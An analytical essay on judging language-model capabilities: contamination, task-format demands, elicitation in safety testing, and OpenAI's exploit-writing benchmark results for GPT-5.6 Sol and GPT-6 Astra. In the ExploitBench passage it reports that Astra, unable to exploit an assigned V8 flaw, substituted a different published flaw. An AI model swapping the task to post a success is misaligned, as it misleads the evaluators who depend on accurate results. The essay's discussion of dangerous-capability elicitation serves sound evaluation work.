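The table shows which conditions researchers have tested on the two causal tasks that matter most for the conjecture. The figures for chains are percentages of correct answers, and those for Corr2Cause are F1 scores.

| Condition | GPT-3, chains | GPT-4, chains | GPT-3, Corr2Cause | GPT-4, Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45 | 100 | 27.8 | 29.1 |
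| Worked examples | 100 | No room to improve | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning on the task | Not measured | Not measured | 85.5 | Not measured |
| Altered questions | 33 | 87 | 47.0, after fine-tuning | Not measured |

The altered chain questions use words instead of letters, and the models answered them without worked examples. The altered Corr2Cause questions have renamed variables. The closest results for Corr2Cause with worked examples come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo.

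Nobody seems to have published a result for GPT-4, or any later GPT model, after fine-tuning on Corr2Cause. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which repeats the Corr2Cause results, lists only four fine-tuned GPT models, all of them GPT-3 models. Without such a result, we can only compare a GPT-3 that was fine-tuned on the task with a GPT-4 that wasn't.

If GPT-4 also reached about 85 and then lost about 39 points on the renamed questions, its better pretraining would seem to help little on this task. If it kept most of its score, it would have learned something more general than GPT-3 did from the same examples.

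But the conjecture is about the questions in *Causal Parrots*, so the most directly relevant missing result is how well GPT-3 would score on words after fine-tuning on letter chains. If it scored about as well as GPT-4, the functional reading would be much more plausible. Outside researchers can no longer run this test because OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3 models.

### Mistaking exposure for ability

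A model can score high because its training data included the test questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of GPT-4 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The samples were small and the newer problems may have been harder, but the gap is hard to explain without some memorization.

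Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who report scores on public tests should either release their training data or publish how much of each test it contains. They compare this to reporting confidence intervals in statistics. They examined the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024, and found that only nine developers met this standard. Four had released their training data and five had published an analysis of its overlap with the tests. The other 21 included the developers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as well as Aleph Alpha, whose Luminous models Zečević and colleagues also tested.

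GPT-4 is one of the nine, but OpenAI's overlap analysis doesn't cover the causal questions in *Causal Parrots*. Zhang and colleagues ask developers to report overlap only for the tests they use themselves, and OpenAI did not use those questions. Outsiders who write their own tests need open training data to check for overlap, or a way to get the developer to search the data for them.

Even a full report of overlap wouldn't show how much the overlap raised the score, since a few copies of a test may have almost no effect. It also wouldn't reveal training on similar questions, which is what the functional reading is about.

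Private test sets keep questions out of training data, but everyone else has to trust whoever holds them. New questions don't stay new for long, and replacing them makes it hard to track progress over time. Some tests include a "canary string", a unique piece of text that developers can search for to filter the test out of training data. BIG-bench introduced this method, but parts of the benchmark still ended up in GPT-4's training data.

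### Mistaking a difficult format for inability

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a low score that a model lacks an ability. A young child may know something but fail a test of it because the question is confusing or the answer is hard to express. Psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to language models and asked whether task demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones.

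They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four tasks, each in two formats:

| Task | Easier format | Harder format |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Write the answer |
| Solve a trick question | Compare the probabilities of two answers | Write the answer |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Measure the word's probability directly | Ask which word comes next |
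| Choose the grammatical sentence | Compare the two sentences' probabilities | Ask which sentence is more grammatical |

In one trick question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though the tempting answer is $3.

The gap between the formats tended to shrink as models got larger, and this effect was statistically significant on every task except the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested ten versions of one model, OLMo 7B, saved at different points in its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, the easier format revealed the ability earlier in training.

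Guessing may explain part of the gap. A model that cannot solve the chair-and-coat problem could still choose the right one of two listed answers about half the time, but it would almost never write "$1.50". The grammar task avoids this problem because both formats offer a choice of two sentences, although its result only just reached significance (p = 0.046). The word task also avoids it because Hu and Frank measured probabilities instead of counting right answers, and its result was much clearer.

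GPT-3's hedging on the chain questions in *Causal Parrots* may be another effect of a demanding format, since the models had to write their own answers. Comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" might have shown that it usually favored the right answer. GPT-4 is still the better choice for someone who needs clear written answers, but its better present performance doesn't show that GPT-3 was unable to link two causes.

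The test format also affects predictions about scale. If larger models handle a difficult format better, scores will rise faster with model size than the ability being tested does. This probably happened with multiple choice on MMLU.

### Elicitation before ruling out a capability

Missing a dangerous capability can be worse than overestimating it, so safety evaluators put a lot of work into elicitation. They try different prompts, give the model tools, allow it several attempts and build programs that guide it through a task. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such techniques can improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would. SemiAnalysis estimates that GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. If the same range applied to these models, good elicitation could be equivalent to about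 40% to 70% of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, cites a similar finding by the research organization METR. On certain agent tasks, results varied much more with the elicitation method than with the model version. The audit concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is really a claim about one test setup.

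Equal treatment can therefore mean giving every model the same prompt or giving each model a prompt that suits it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from an international network that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It advises evaluators to mark every model's answers in the same way, but not always to use the same prompt. A fixed prompt is right for testing how models respond to that prompt, but evaluators may need a different prompt for each model to find out what it can do. NAAIMES also warns that elicitation can overfit, which makes a model look better than it is. Zečević and colleagues may have overfit in this way when they used the test questions themselves to choose the number of worked examples that gave GPT-3 its best score.

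Limits on time and computing can also be unfair. The AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* (2026) cites the institute's earlier finding that tests with fixed budgets can underestimate what agents can do, especially newer agents. Some current tests need hundreds of millions of tokens, so many evaluators can't afford to remove the limits.

Some developers also count fine-tuning as elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to use "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" to avoid underestimating its models. The review gave this part of the plan half marks because the developer had not shown that its efforts would match those of a determined attacker.

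People who call GPT-4 "only" a fine-tuned GPT-3 discount abilities that appear after fine-tuning. Safety evaluators count those abilities, because someone else who can fine-tune the model could get the same result, and they don't need to know whether the training added the ability or brought it out. By their standard, GPT-3's score of 27.8 on Corr2Cause before fine-tuning on the task was not good evidence that the model couldn't be made to do it.

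OpenAI used a milder method in some of its biological tests of Astra, also testing a "helpful-only" version meant to show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the standard version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, both below OpenAI's provisional warning level of 0.60. Refusals therefore don't seem to explain the low score. But a model that doesn't refuse has not necessarily practiced the task, so fine-tuning on similar data might still raise the score.

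*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. A low score is more convincing after several kinds of elicitation have failed, but someone may still find a better method.

### Explaining the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's cybersecurity results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, raise many of the same problems as the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-4:

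| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| Newly disclosed flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Newly disclosed flaws, with fewer limits | 11.5% | Not reported |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the results. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

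The two tests score success differently, so Astra's drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure contamination. ExploitBench gives partial credit for up to 16 steps toward a full attack, while the newer test measures how often the model completes the attack. A model that completed 12 steps for every flaw would score 75% on ExploitBench and 0% on the newer test, even if it had never seen any of the flaws. Some of the new flaws may also be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules.

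Comparing the two models is more useful. Astra did much better than Sol on new flaws that neither is likely to have seen in training, so memory of those flaws can't explain its lead. But the size of the lead depends on the limits. OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% an artifact of a 300-turn cap, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's lower score and about three and a half times its higher one.

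SRE-Bench, in which models work out what a program does without its source code, suggests that Astra is more than a more consistent Sol. The benchmark's programs were developed privately, so contamination is unlikely. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task and its attempts were independent, it would have solved about 96% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. It solved only 68.7%, so it must have failed repeatedly on some tasks, and Astra solved most of those.

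None of this shows why Astra is better. OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so it changed several things at once. It also says it gave Astra targeted training for professional work, but its announcement mentions no such training for writing attacks.

Astra's gains over Sol on other tests are uneven. On AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol scored 18.1%. The two models are almost equal on a general intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (61.2 and 60.9) and at predicting which variants of a virus's outer shell will assemble properly (0.528 and 0.529). This pattern fits targeted training better than a general benefit of size, but tests also differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

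To find the cause, OpenAI would first have to give both models the same generous limits and score the old and new flaws the same way. It could then fine-tune both on the same large set of older flaws and test them on new ones. If Sol caught up, practice on the task would probably explain most of Astra's lead. If Astra stayed ahead, OpenAI could test each model's base version and several versions saved during reinforcement learning to see when the gap appeared.

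Measuring the effect of size would need a separate experiment. OpenAI could train smaller models by Astra's method and plot their scores on the new flaws against compute, as it did for programming problems before it released GPT-4. Outsiders can compare the released models on new tests with equal limits, but they can't do the rest without access to the weights and training data.
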